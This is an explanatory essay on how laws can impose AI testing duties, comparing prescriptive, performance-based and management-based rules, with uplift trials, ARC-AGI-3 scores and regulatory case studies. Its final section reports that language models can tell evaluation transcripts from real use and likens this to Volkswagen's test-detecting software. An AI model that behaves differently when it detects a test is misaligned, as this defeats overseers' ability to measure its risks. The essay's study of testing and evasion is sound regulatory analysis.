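# Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based regulation of AI testing

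## Kinds of rules and what an AI testing duty is

An AI testing duty is a legal obligation on a company to evaluate an AI model, or to plan, document or report such an evaluation. Legislators have begun to write these duties for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws discussed here are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (amended in March 2026) and the European Union's AI Act, which comes with a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show compliance. The two state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All three laws are meant to prevent rare, very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make.

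A legislature that wants such models tested can specify the test, set the result a model must reach, or order the company to design its own testing, write it down and follow it. It can also forbid the harm without mentioning testing. These options create quite different obligations, and the wording of a clause does not always show which one the legislature chose. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the testing involves.

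### How developers test frontier models

The simplest evaluation is a capability test, or benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring key. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the test and compare scores. Biology benchmarks mostly cover factual knowledge and short computer tasks, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out, and they miss the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

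In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can change tactics as they go. One success proves that the model can give such help, but it is weak evidence of how many people would benefit. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming alone gives no stable basis for deciding whether a model makes non-experts in general more capable than public tools already do.

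Researchers call that difference uplift, and measuring it takes an experiment with a comparison group. Hong and colleagues ran one over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks in a real laboratory that together model the steps for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models got further through the intermediate steps, and the researchers' later pooled analysis estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. With so few completions, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the models are now more than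 a year old.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result on computer-based tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The two results are compatible because answering hard biology questions and keeping cells alive are different skills. But either study would satisfy a law that only required "an uplift study".

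Anyone designing such a study has to settle several other matters which can swing the result:

- **Who counts as a novice.** For biology, Gupta and colleagues took people who had passed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but had not finished a degree in the field.
- **What the comparison is.** Gupta and colleagues compared the model with ordinary internet search. The developer behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared its model with Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model, which answers a question about added risk in a world where Kimi K3 already exists.
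- **What the participants produce and who grades it.** Gupta and colleagues asked for written attack plans aimed at 100 or more casualties, and experts who did not know which group had written a plan scored it for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.
- **What size of effect matters.** In the Amazon study, model-assisted plans sometimes earned expert-level ratings for instruction, yet the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

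The meaning of "uplift" is unsettled. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses the term for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it only for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks.

All of these methods depend on elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do. A model looks weaker than it is if it refuses a question or a tester prompts it badly. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests and gave participants four hours of training, but they still struggled to get accurate answers on one of the harder tasks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

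Somebody also has to decide how much capability is too much. Developers do this with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will act, usually by adding safeguards. They publish these thresholds in documents that set out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which California law calls frontier AI frameworks. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to meet that law. Its second tier for biological and chemical weapons begins where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold at significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining, and then deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

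Neither company defines its threshold by a test score. OpenAI uses scores as proxies, adds evidence such as expert red-teaming, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A legislator who wants to write a test or a pass mark into law would have to settle what both companies have left to judgment.

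### Planning, acting and outputs

The standard account of that legislator's choices, Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), predates modern AI. It divides any organisation's work into planning, acting and producing outputs. Outputs include the goods a firm sells and its effects on everyone else, such as pollution or accidents. Regulators always want to change those effects, but they can intervene at any of the three stages.

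A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation, applies at the acting stage. It specifies the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must follow. A performance-based rule applies to outputs. It sets a measurable result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. It requires a firm to analyse its own risks, draw up a plan for handling them and usually to follow the plan and keep records.

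The US food safety rules for meat and poultry plants are an example of management-based regulation. Each firm identifies the hazards in its own process, picks the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point and decides how often to check. The firm needs no official approval before it starts work, but inspectors can look at the plan and the records later, and can find a violation if the plan falls short of the regulation or if contaminated food leaves the plant. Other management-based rules do require approval or an outside audit. Coglianese and Lazer treat these differences as variations within one kind of rule. They matter for AI because they determine whether anyone besides the developer judges the plan.

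A test can appear in more than one kind of rule. A rule that requires a developer to run a given test is prescriptive, because it fixes an action. If the rule instead requires the product to pass that test, it fixes a result, and Coglianese and Lazer class it as a performance standard. Under the prescriptive rule, a developer whose model scored alarmingly high on a test of weapons knowledge would still have complied by running the test properly.

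### The four-cell grid

In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, published *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a study for the federal pipeline safety agency. Its second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, sorts rules by two distinctions. The first is between means and ends, or whether a rule requires an action or an outcome. The second is between micro and macro, which roughly mean specific and general. A micro rule targets one contributor to a problem, or one path leading to it, while a macro rule directs the firm to the ultimate problem.

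"General" here describes a rule's target, not how vaguely the legislature wrote it. US car safety rules are micro because each deals with one factor, such as brakes or lights. The fuel economy rules are macro because the regulator sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and leaves weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the manufacturer.

| Kind of rule | Academies' term | What the law fixes | Examples from the Academies |
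|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Micro-means | A particular action | Install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at a set interval |
| Performance-based rule | Micro-ends | A particular result | A component passes a test for shock resistance; sulphur dioxide emissions stay below a limit |
| Management-based rule | Macro-means | Analysis and planning directed at the overall risk | Analyse threats and risks; establish and carry out a safety management programme |
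| General duty | Macro-ends | Avoidance of the ultimate harm | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

The grid adds the general duty to the three kinds of rules in the 2003 scheme. The best-known American example is in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A duty like this does not specify precautions, but people take them because they could face penalties or liability. The Academies give the example of cleaners who put a warning sign on a wet floor because someone might slip and the building's owner might have to pay. A macro-ends rule can contain a number, as the fuel economy average does, but general duties usually don't.

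Otherwise the grid closely matches the 2003 scheme, because the committee adapted it from earlier work by one of its members, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. The match is therefore not independent evidence that these are the right categories. The categories are useful because they separate obligations that everyday labels do not distinguish.

Those labels are confusing, especially "performance-based". Some regulators apply it to management-based rules, and the Academies' list of common labels has it in both cells. Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, the study's staff director, call this mislabelling in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), because a management-based rule does not oblige a firm to show any reduction in risk. "Prescriptive" is nearly as confusing. In ordinary English a management-based rule is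 prescriptive too, since it tells managers what to do. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum use the word for both fixed means and fixed results, which they also call "guardrails", and argue that neither suits a technology as varied and fast-changing as AI. Here "prescriptive" refers to fixed means only. This separates two problems that their argument treats together: a regulator may not know which test to order, and it may be unable to measure the result it wants.

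### Where disclosure rules fit

Much AI legislation requires companies to publish information, but disclosure is not a separate category of rule. Coglianese and Lazer classify it by purpose. If a legislature only wants to inform the public better, disclosure is the goal, and the rule may be prescriptive (print this label in this form) or performance-based (make sure buyers know). If it wants managers to notice the harm their firm may do and act differently, Coglianese and Lazer count the rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation, because planning starts with gathering information. The Academies make much the same distinction.

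Purpose is an awkward test, though, because legislatures often have several purposes, and the same published document can inform voters and worry a chief executive. It also helps to ask what a company must have done in order to comply. A company must have a testing plan to publish one, but a company that ran no tests can meet a duty to publish "the results of any tests" by truthfully reporting none. Both are testing duties in the broad sense used here, but only the duty to publish a plan requires the developer to think about testing before it releases a model. Even that duty falls short of full management-based regulation, which, as Coglianese and Lazer stress, also requires firms to build procedures on what they learn.

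### One duty written four ways

Suppose a legislature worries that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, and treats an attack with such a weapon as the ultimate problem. The four clauses below are invented.

A prescriptive rule might read, "Before release, the developer shall run a trial with at least 150 novices, assign them at random to the model or to internet search alone, switch off the model's safety filters, and file the results within 30 days." The developer breaks this rule if it recruits 90 people or leaves the filters on. An inspector would check the recruitment records, the trial protocol and the filing date. Even if the trial showed that the model doubled the novices' success, the developer could file that result and release the model.

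A *performance-based* rule might read, "The developer shall not release a model if novices who use it complete the laboratory workflow more than 1.5 times as often as novices with internet search alone." Compliance depends on the result, so the inspector must examine the measurement or repeat it. The rule must also specify how to treat statistical uncertainty. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, well under the limit, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A model with those results passes if the law uses the central estimate and fails if the developer must show that the true figure is below 1.5.

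A *management-based* rule might read, "The developer shall assess how its model could help someone make a biological weapon, write a plan for testing this, state which findings would lead it to add safeguards, follow the plan, keep records and review the plan every year." The developer chooses the test. It breaches the rule if it has no plan, leaves out a required element or departs from the plan. An inspector would check that the plan meets the statute and that the records show the developer followed it. A developer that planned a weak test and carried it out as written may well have complied.

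A *general duty* might read: "The developer shall not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of helping someone to carry out a biological attack." This clause does not mention testing, so strictly it imposes no duty to test, though a careful company would probably test anyway. A court or regulator, perhaps after an attack, would ask what risk the model created and whether that risk was reasonable, and test results would be part of the evidence.

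Real statutes mix these forms. The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine management-based safety rules with narrower ones aimed at particular sources of risk, so a label for a whole law can mislead and the sorting has to go clause by clause. For each clause, it is worth asking:

- What must the firm do?
- What would count as a breach?
- What would an inspector look at?

Some clauses, such as "the developer shall conduct adversarial testing", are harder to classify than the four above. This one names a method, which sounds prescriptive, but the developer still decides who attacks the model, for how long and with what aim. The developer clearly breaches the clause only by doing no such testing, and an inspector would look for evidence that some took place. Coglianese and Crum list red-teaming among the practices that a management-based rule could require, and a clause this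 bare seems better read as management-based. Each detail the legislature adds, such as a minimum number of hours or a fixed set of attacks, makes the clause more prescriptive.

Another clause might require the developer to "describe how it tests for catastrophic risk". The developer breaches it by giving no description or a false one, and the inspector reads a document. If the clause instead required the developer to "describe and carry out adequate tests", it would still be management-based, because the developer would still design the tests. But the inspector could then examine the tests and check whether the participants were novices, whether anyone tried hard to elicit the model's abilities and whether the sample was large enough to detect an effect.

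## Rules that fix the test

Under a prescriptive testing duty, the regulator makes the main decisions about a test before any company runs it. It sets a method, such as a randomised trial with novices, and may also set the timing (before release), the staff (two biologists from outside the company) and their access (20 working days with a version of the model that has no safety filters). The developer does what the rule requires and keeps proof, which an inspector later checks against the rule.

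The inspector doesn't have to judge whether the test is a good way to look for danger, because the regulator decided that when it wrote the rule. The rule is therefore only as good as the test the regulator chose, which has to suit every company the rule covers for as long as the rule is in force.

### The homogeneity condition

Coglianese and Lazer treat the choice between kinds of rule as a question of cost. They argue that if research, monitoring and enforcement were free, a government could write an infinitely detailed rule and revise it with every new technology. Because real agencies have to ration their effort, prescribing the means makes sense when they can work out a good method once and apply it widely. That requires a homogeneous sector, in which most firms have similar operations at a given time and their technology stays fairly stable over the years. Prescriptive rules work less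 well the further a sector departs from either condition.

A rule that ignores differences between firms can be over-inclusive, forcing some of them to spend more on a precaution than it is worth. It can also be under-inclusive, demanding too little where more effort would be justified. If a law required every frontier developer to run a trial with 150 novices and a laboratory task, the trial would be wasted on a model with almost no knowledge of biology. It would also miss the main danger of a model that mostly helps trained biologists, or of one that is good at breaking into computer networks. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI tools. Under such a ban, a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban may even keep developers from finding and fixing the problem.

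A fixed test can become outdated, as American meat inspection shows. A law from the early twentieth century required government inspectors to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff". Microbes are hard to detect this way. As concern about them grew, the US Department of Agriculture issued the planning rules for meat and poultry plants in 1996, about nine decades after the law was passed. "Poke and sniff" was still required by law when Coglianese and Lazer wrote in 2003.

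Prescription also weakens the incentive to innovate, because a firm that must use a particular method gains little by inventing a cheaper or more effective one. Coglianese and Lazer describe this risk in pollution law, where firms that have to buy particular control equipment may rely on it and neglect process changes that would reduce their use of toxic chemicals. The loss of innovation could be greater in AI testing, because researchers are still developing the methods. A developer that found a better way to draw out a model's abilities would have to pay for the mandated test as well as its own.

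### How alike frontier developers are

Frontier AI meets the first half of the condition better than many industries do, because its companies are more alike. The US workplace rules on chemical accidents, one of the case studies in Coglianese and Lazer, cover pharmaceutical firms, the petroleum industry and public wastewater plants. Only a few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and they make much the same product. OpenAI and Anthropic also describe their thresholds for biological weapons in similar terms.

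Coglianese and Crum consider AI too varied for fixed rules, but their examples of harm come from products as varied as self-driving cars, social media feeds and image classifiers. A law on frontier models covers a much narrower class of products and a short list of catastrophic harms, so their argument has less force here, though it still has some. They accept that it could be reasonable to require an AI-assisted car brake to pass the same test as any other brake, but they expect such tests to be harder to apply to general-purpose models because people use them in so many ways.

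The small number of companies also makes it easier for a regulator to study each one closely. But that helps with any kind of rule, and a common test method saves less work when only a few firms will use it.

Stability is the harder condition to meet because developers release new models every few months, and a test that suited one generation may be useless for the next.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

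The speed of this is easiest to measure on a public test with a long run of scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes it as a measure of how efficiently a system copes with unfamiliar tasks. The test is carefully built, its designers meant it to be hard, and systems from almost every major developer have taken it. However, it doesn't test for dangerous abilities, and none of the three laws names it.

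When ARC-AGI-3 came out on March 25, 2026, people could solve all of the games and frontier AI scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needs, rather than just counting games won, and penalises wasted moves heavily, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The four models in The Decoder's report scored between 0.00% and 0.37%. Scores had changed little by early May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

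Scores then rose sharply. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table, lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on July 9, 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on July 24 and 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 on September 2. By mid-November it listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The test therefore barely distinguished the leading models in spring, when they all scored near zero, or, by the table's figures, in late autumn, when they all scored near 100%. It still separated them from weaker models, such as xAI's Grok 4.7, which scored about 10% in September.

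New York amended its RAISE Act in the same month that ARC-AGI-3 came out. If legislators had written that test into the law, the first near-perfect score would have come just over five months later.

Part of the rise came from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second setup, adapted to each developer's models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the standard scores of three leading models, which appear below beside their adapted scores. Fable 5.2's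 higher score is from ARC Prize's table, which doesn't name the setup, but it was presumably the adapted one.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard setup still separates these models clearly, so ARC-AGI-3 still has some use for comparing them. But their order depends on the setup, with Fable ahead of Astra on one and behind it on the other. Using the common interface also lowers scores by very different amounts, from about 16 points for Fable to almost 48 for Argon. Developers that look alike to a regulator can differ in ways that change the result of a uniform test.

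A statute would therefore have to fix the setup as well as the test, and developers may dispute the choice. In July OpenAI published *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which contrasts ARC Prize's generic setup with commercial developers' practice of adapting the software around a model to its particular features. ARC Prize had chosen the generic setup to make weaknesses visible and comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable because the two setups measure different things, and ARC Prize now reports them separately. The adapted setup matters more for a law concerned with dangerous abilities, since someone who wants to misuse a model will not limit themselves to a minimal interface. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a test of weapons knowledge and the law had required the generic setup, a model capable of 99.9% would have scored 62.7%.

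A rule that names the test and the setup but not the reasoning effort would let a developer comply while reporting any of a wide range of scores. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected.

The tests that the three laws are mainly about, such as laboratory trials with novices, won't hit their ceiling as fast as a set of puzzles. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only about one participant in 17 completed the core sequence, which leaves plenty of room for better models to raise that share. But other parts of a trial do become outdated. "Internet search alone" becomes a less realistic comparison as more people use AI models for ordinary searches, and four hours of training suited to a 2025 chatbot may be poor preparation for using a system that carries out long tasks by itself. The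 ARC-AGI-3 scores are good evidence that a fixed test can become outdated within months, but they don't establish that every test will.

A legislature could let an agency keep the list of required tests, which would avoid amending the statute each time a test stopped working. The agency would still need to notice the problem quickly and have a replacement ready. ARC Prize, which specialises in building such tests, plans to launch its next one in early 2027, according to Faisal, some months after GPT-6 reached the top of the current one. If the law instead required "the latest version" of a private organisation's test, that organisation would in effect be writing part of the law.

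### Requirements that age quickly and slowly

The parts of a rule that depend on models' current abilities or testers' current habits go out of date quickly. These include named tests, prompting methods, software setups, comparison models and pass marks. For example, a rule requiring extra safeguards for any model that scored 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would not have applied to any model in ARC Prize's table before September. In the autumn, it would have applied to Gemini 4 Argon on the adapted setup but not on the standard one, where the model scored a fraction of a point below the threshold.

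Other details depend on how companies and inspectors work, and these change much more slowly:

- **Testing before release.** A result that arrives after the public has the model comes too late to inform the decision to release it, whatever the test was.
- **Minimum time and access for evaluators.** Outside testers who get two days with a heavily filtered model will learn little about what it can do, and this was as true of older models as it is of new ones.
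- **Record retention.** An inspector can't reconstruct a test if the developer has deleted the prompts, the model's answers and the settings.
- **Reporting deadlines.** A government that learns of a serious incident after six months can do less about it than one that learns within days.

Both state laws set deadlines of this last kind for safety incidents, and the EU's Code of Practice includes some details about evaluators' time and access.

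Even rules that age slowly can become outdated. Twenty working days might be more than enough for a question-and-answer test but too short for a study of a model that works on its own for days at a time. A requirement to test before release also misses any danger that arises while a company uses a model internally. The wording of a rule can also affect how well it lasts. OpenAI alone went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 between March and November 2026, with four other numbered versions in between, and a duty to test once a year could have missed most of them. A duty to test each new model before release would have covered them all, however quickly they appeared.

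### The case for prescription

Prescriptive rules have advantages, although the literature on AI regulation tends to treat them as a mistake to avoid. They are easy to check. An inspector with modest technical knowledge can establish whether outside testers had 20 working days with the model, and a court can penalise a developer that gave them 12 without hearing rival experts on what good testing involves. This matters for a new agency that has few specialists and regulates companies with many. Developers also benefit because they know in advance exactly what they must do.

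Fixed methods also make results comparable. When no method is prescribed, developers choose different baselines, as OpenAI and the developer of the Beam model did, and nobody can rank the two companies' models by risk from those results. A common method would at least test each model in the same way. ARC Prize defends its standard setup for the same reason. A common computer-based test need not be expensive. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory trial with 150 people would take much more time and staff.

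The third advantage is that precise wording is hard to evade. If the law only requires a developer to "conduct adversarial testing", two of its own employees could satisfy it in an afternoon. Requiring 200 hours of testing by outsiders prevents this. But the law has to define all the important terms precisely. A right to "access" is of little use if the developer may supply an early version of the model, or one that refuses every dangerous question.

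These advantages are strongest for requirements that age slowly, where the regulator can know what to order and the order will still make sense in a few years. The usual objection that rules stifle innovation is weak here, because a duty to keep records or to test before release doesn't stop anyone from inventing a better test. The case for naming a particular test holds only where the aim is to compare results over time or between companies, the test can be replaced quickly, and developers must also run their own tests. Without that last condition, a developer could meet its whole legal duty with a test that no longer reveals anything about its newest model.

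Even a well-chosen prescriptive rule secures only the conditions for good testing. Outside evaluators with 20 days, an unfiltered model and complete records can still spend the time on easy questions.

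## Rules that fix the result

A performance-based duty requires the developer to achieve a specified result. If a model doubled novices' success in the laboratory and the legal limit was 1.5 times, the developer could not just report that finding and release the model. It would have to choose between retraining the model, adding safeguards and keeping it off the market.

Governments like to let companies choose how to reach the required result, since companies usually know their own products better than any regulator. A carmaker, for example, can meet an emissions limit by adjusting the fuel mixture, changing the car's size and weight, fitting pollution controls or combining these (Cary Coglianese, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, The Regulatory Review). The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations all favoured performance-based rules. But Coglianese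 (2017) writes in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that researchers have done little to test how well these rules work, and that the case for them remains largely theoretical.

### Measure, limit, method and freedom

Besides leaving that choice open, a performance-based duty names something to measure, sets a limit on it and says how to measure it.

The limit can be vague or precise. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), a summary of a workshop of American regulators and researchers, compares two possible rules about plants beside railway tracks. One requires the railway to stop plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and the other to keep them at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure but has to judge whether plants are a fire hazard. Enforcing a ban on AI models that give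 novices "significant help" would also require judgment.

A limit on a model's score also means little unless the law specifies the test and its settings. A performance-based rule can therefore go out of date as quickly as a rule that requires a particular test.

Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which officials dislike doing in public. In a survey of American officials who help write building codes, only 20% felt comfortable specifying a number for acceptable loss of life (described in May (2004), *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*). The EU's Code of Practice has AI developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

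### The measurability condition

Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance-based regulation is practical when the government can cheaply measure either the harm itself or a proxy that tracks it closely. The proxy can be indirect. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns.

In American meat inspection, whether regulators could enforce a limit on a proxy depended on the science behind it. As May explains, the Department of Agriculture could enforce a limit on Salmonella because rigorous studies of the bacterium supported standards for different types of food. It had no comparable data on E. coli, so its criteria for that bacterium were not enforceable. Plants still had to test for E. coli and compare the results with the criteria, but officials mainly checked that the plants did the testing.

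The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to measure. A smokestack monitor can continuously record what a factory emits, but no instrument records how close a nuclear plant is to a meltdown, so regulators have to predict the risk with models. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead report that these models cannot cover every scenario and that they depend on assumptions, such as how people react to a fire alarm. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its own model so that its plans look safe.

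A biological attack that an AI model made possible is much more like a nuclear meltdown than like smokestack emissions. A regulator cannot wait to count such attacks before deciding whether a model is safe, so it has to rely on tests. A short calculation shows that these tests can establish little, even when the model passes all of them.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails, by giving dangerous help, in a proportion *p* of attempts. A tester makes *n* attempts and sees no failures. If the attempts are independent of one another and representative of real use, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

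(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

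After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. To support a claim of "below 1 in 100,000" with the same confidence, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the developer needs about 474,000 trials to support the same claim.

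A developer could easily send a model 300,000 automated prompts, but experiments with people are harder to run at that scale. A trial with 300,000 participants would be almost 2,000 times as large as the one by Hong and colleagues. A record of real-world safety accumulates even more slowly. If each year counts as one trial, three years without a catastrophe are compatible with an annual risk of up to 63%.

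Real tests also provide weaker evidence than the formula assumes, because the trials are seldom independent. A tester might write ten scenarios in 30 wordings each, for 300 prompts. If the model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the tester has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

The trials are also unrepresentative. Testers try the requests they have thought of, while an attacker looks for one they missed, tries repeatedly and may share whatever works. A model could fail on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests but on nearly every request that uses a particular trick. Once somebody publishes the trick, the original figure is no longer a good measure of the danger. Red-teaming helps to find such tricks, but red-teamers pick the attacks most likely to succeed, so their results are not a random sample and cannot be used to calculate a failure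 rate. Users may also give the model tools that the testers did not, and the developer may update it the following month.

### What novice uplift leaves out

A regulator that cannot measure the catastrophe could limit something that comes earlier in the chain of events. For biological weapons the obvious candidate is novice uplift. It is a reasonable thing to study, but a limit on it would miss a good deal:

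- **People with more skill.** A model may do little for a beginner who cannot keep cells alive and a lot for a trained biologist who is stuck on one step.
- **The rest of the attack.** Besides building a virus, an attacker would have to obtain materials, avoid detection and release the result.
- **The number of people who would try.** The same uplift is more dangerous in a model with a billion users than in one with a few thousand.
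- **The product's safeguards.** A trial without filters measures what the model can do, which may differ greatly from what the public version will do.

Nobody can check how well uplift tracks harm. To set a good limit on emissions, a regulator needs to know how exposure affects health, and Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead note that even this relationship is sometimes poorly understood. For uplift, there is no series of AI-assisted attacks from which to estimate the equivalent relationship. A limit of 1.5 times would block a model if uplift were measured on the computer-based tasks that Zhang and colleagues set, but might allow it if uplift were measured on the laboratory tasks, and no data show which measure tracks harm more closely.

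Companies also design their products around whatever the law measures. The first American performance test for airbags used crash dummies the size of an average man. Carmakers built airbags that passed the test and protected many people, but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. The government eventually required dummies of several sizes. Coglianese calls this tunnel vision in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, and gives medicine bottles as another example. Manufacturers met a standard for child resistance with containers that many adults could hardly open. Some adults left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A limit on novice uplift would similarly give a developer a reason to concentrate on what novices ask and neglect what experts ask.

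### Emissions software and leaking buildings

Vehicle emissions should suit a performance-based rule well, because instruments can measure the pollutants directly. Yet manufacturers twice got round the American limits.

In the 1990s, makers of heavy diesel truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but according to the Environmental Protection Agency, their computers changed the fuel mix after some time on the open road to improve performance, and emissions rose. The companies disputed that this was illegal and settled for $83 million in 1998. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides and say they may have contributed to over 4,100 premature deaths.

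Volkswagen installed software that detected an emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The deception lasted nearly seven years. Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review that it came to light only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

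Volkswagen committed fraud, using "defeat devices" that the law already banned. The engine makers' conduct was closer to what Coglianese calls teaching to the test, where a firm meets the wording of a standard but undermines its purpose. He accepts that companies can game any kind of rule. Performance standards are especially vulnerable because they give a company freedom over everything except the test.

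Regulators can defend themselves by also measuring outside the test, as the researcher did on the road. An AI regulator could sample real conversations to check whether a model's filters work as well in use as they did in the laboratory. But sampling would not directly measure the risk of catastrophe, because regulators hope there will never be one to observe.

In New Zealand, hardly anyone checked how buildings performed. The Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed building rules with broad objectives. According to May, builders then adopted cheap new wall claddings that let in water, a problem that began to show in the mid-1990s. The code had no objective for providing shelter and barely covered keeping out moisture. Private certifiers, many of them poorly trained, competed with local councils to approve buildings, and developers could choose between them. The Act did not require inspections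 during construction. Approval standards fell, and neither councils nor certifiers could judge how the new claddings would perform.

Early reports suggested that up to 18,000 homes were affected, and Coglianese later gave a figure of nearly 90,000 buildings. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers put the liability at 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars.

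May blames the performance standard only in part. He thinks New Zealand's government wanted flexibility without paying for the oversight it required. Similar claddings leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the building rules were more prescriptive, but authorities there noticed sooner and changed the rules. New Zealand kept performance-based regulation when it replaced the system in 2004, though in a more conservative form, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. May's argument is persuasive, and it makes the case a warning about weak inspection more than about performance standards. The warning applies to AI because evaluators also have few settled methods for judging a new kind of product.

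### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that could recognise a test. Language models can often do this although nobody designed them to.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each commercial developer's family scored highest, which suggests that the ability to recognize tests is growing.

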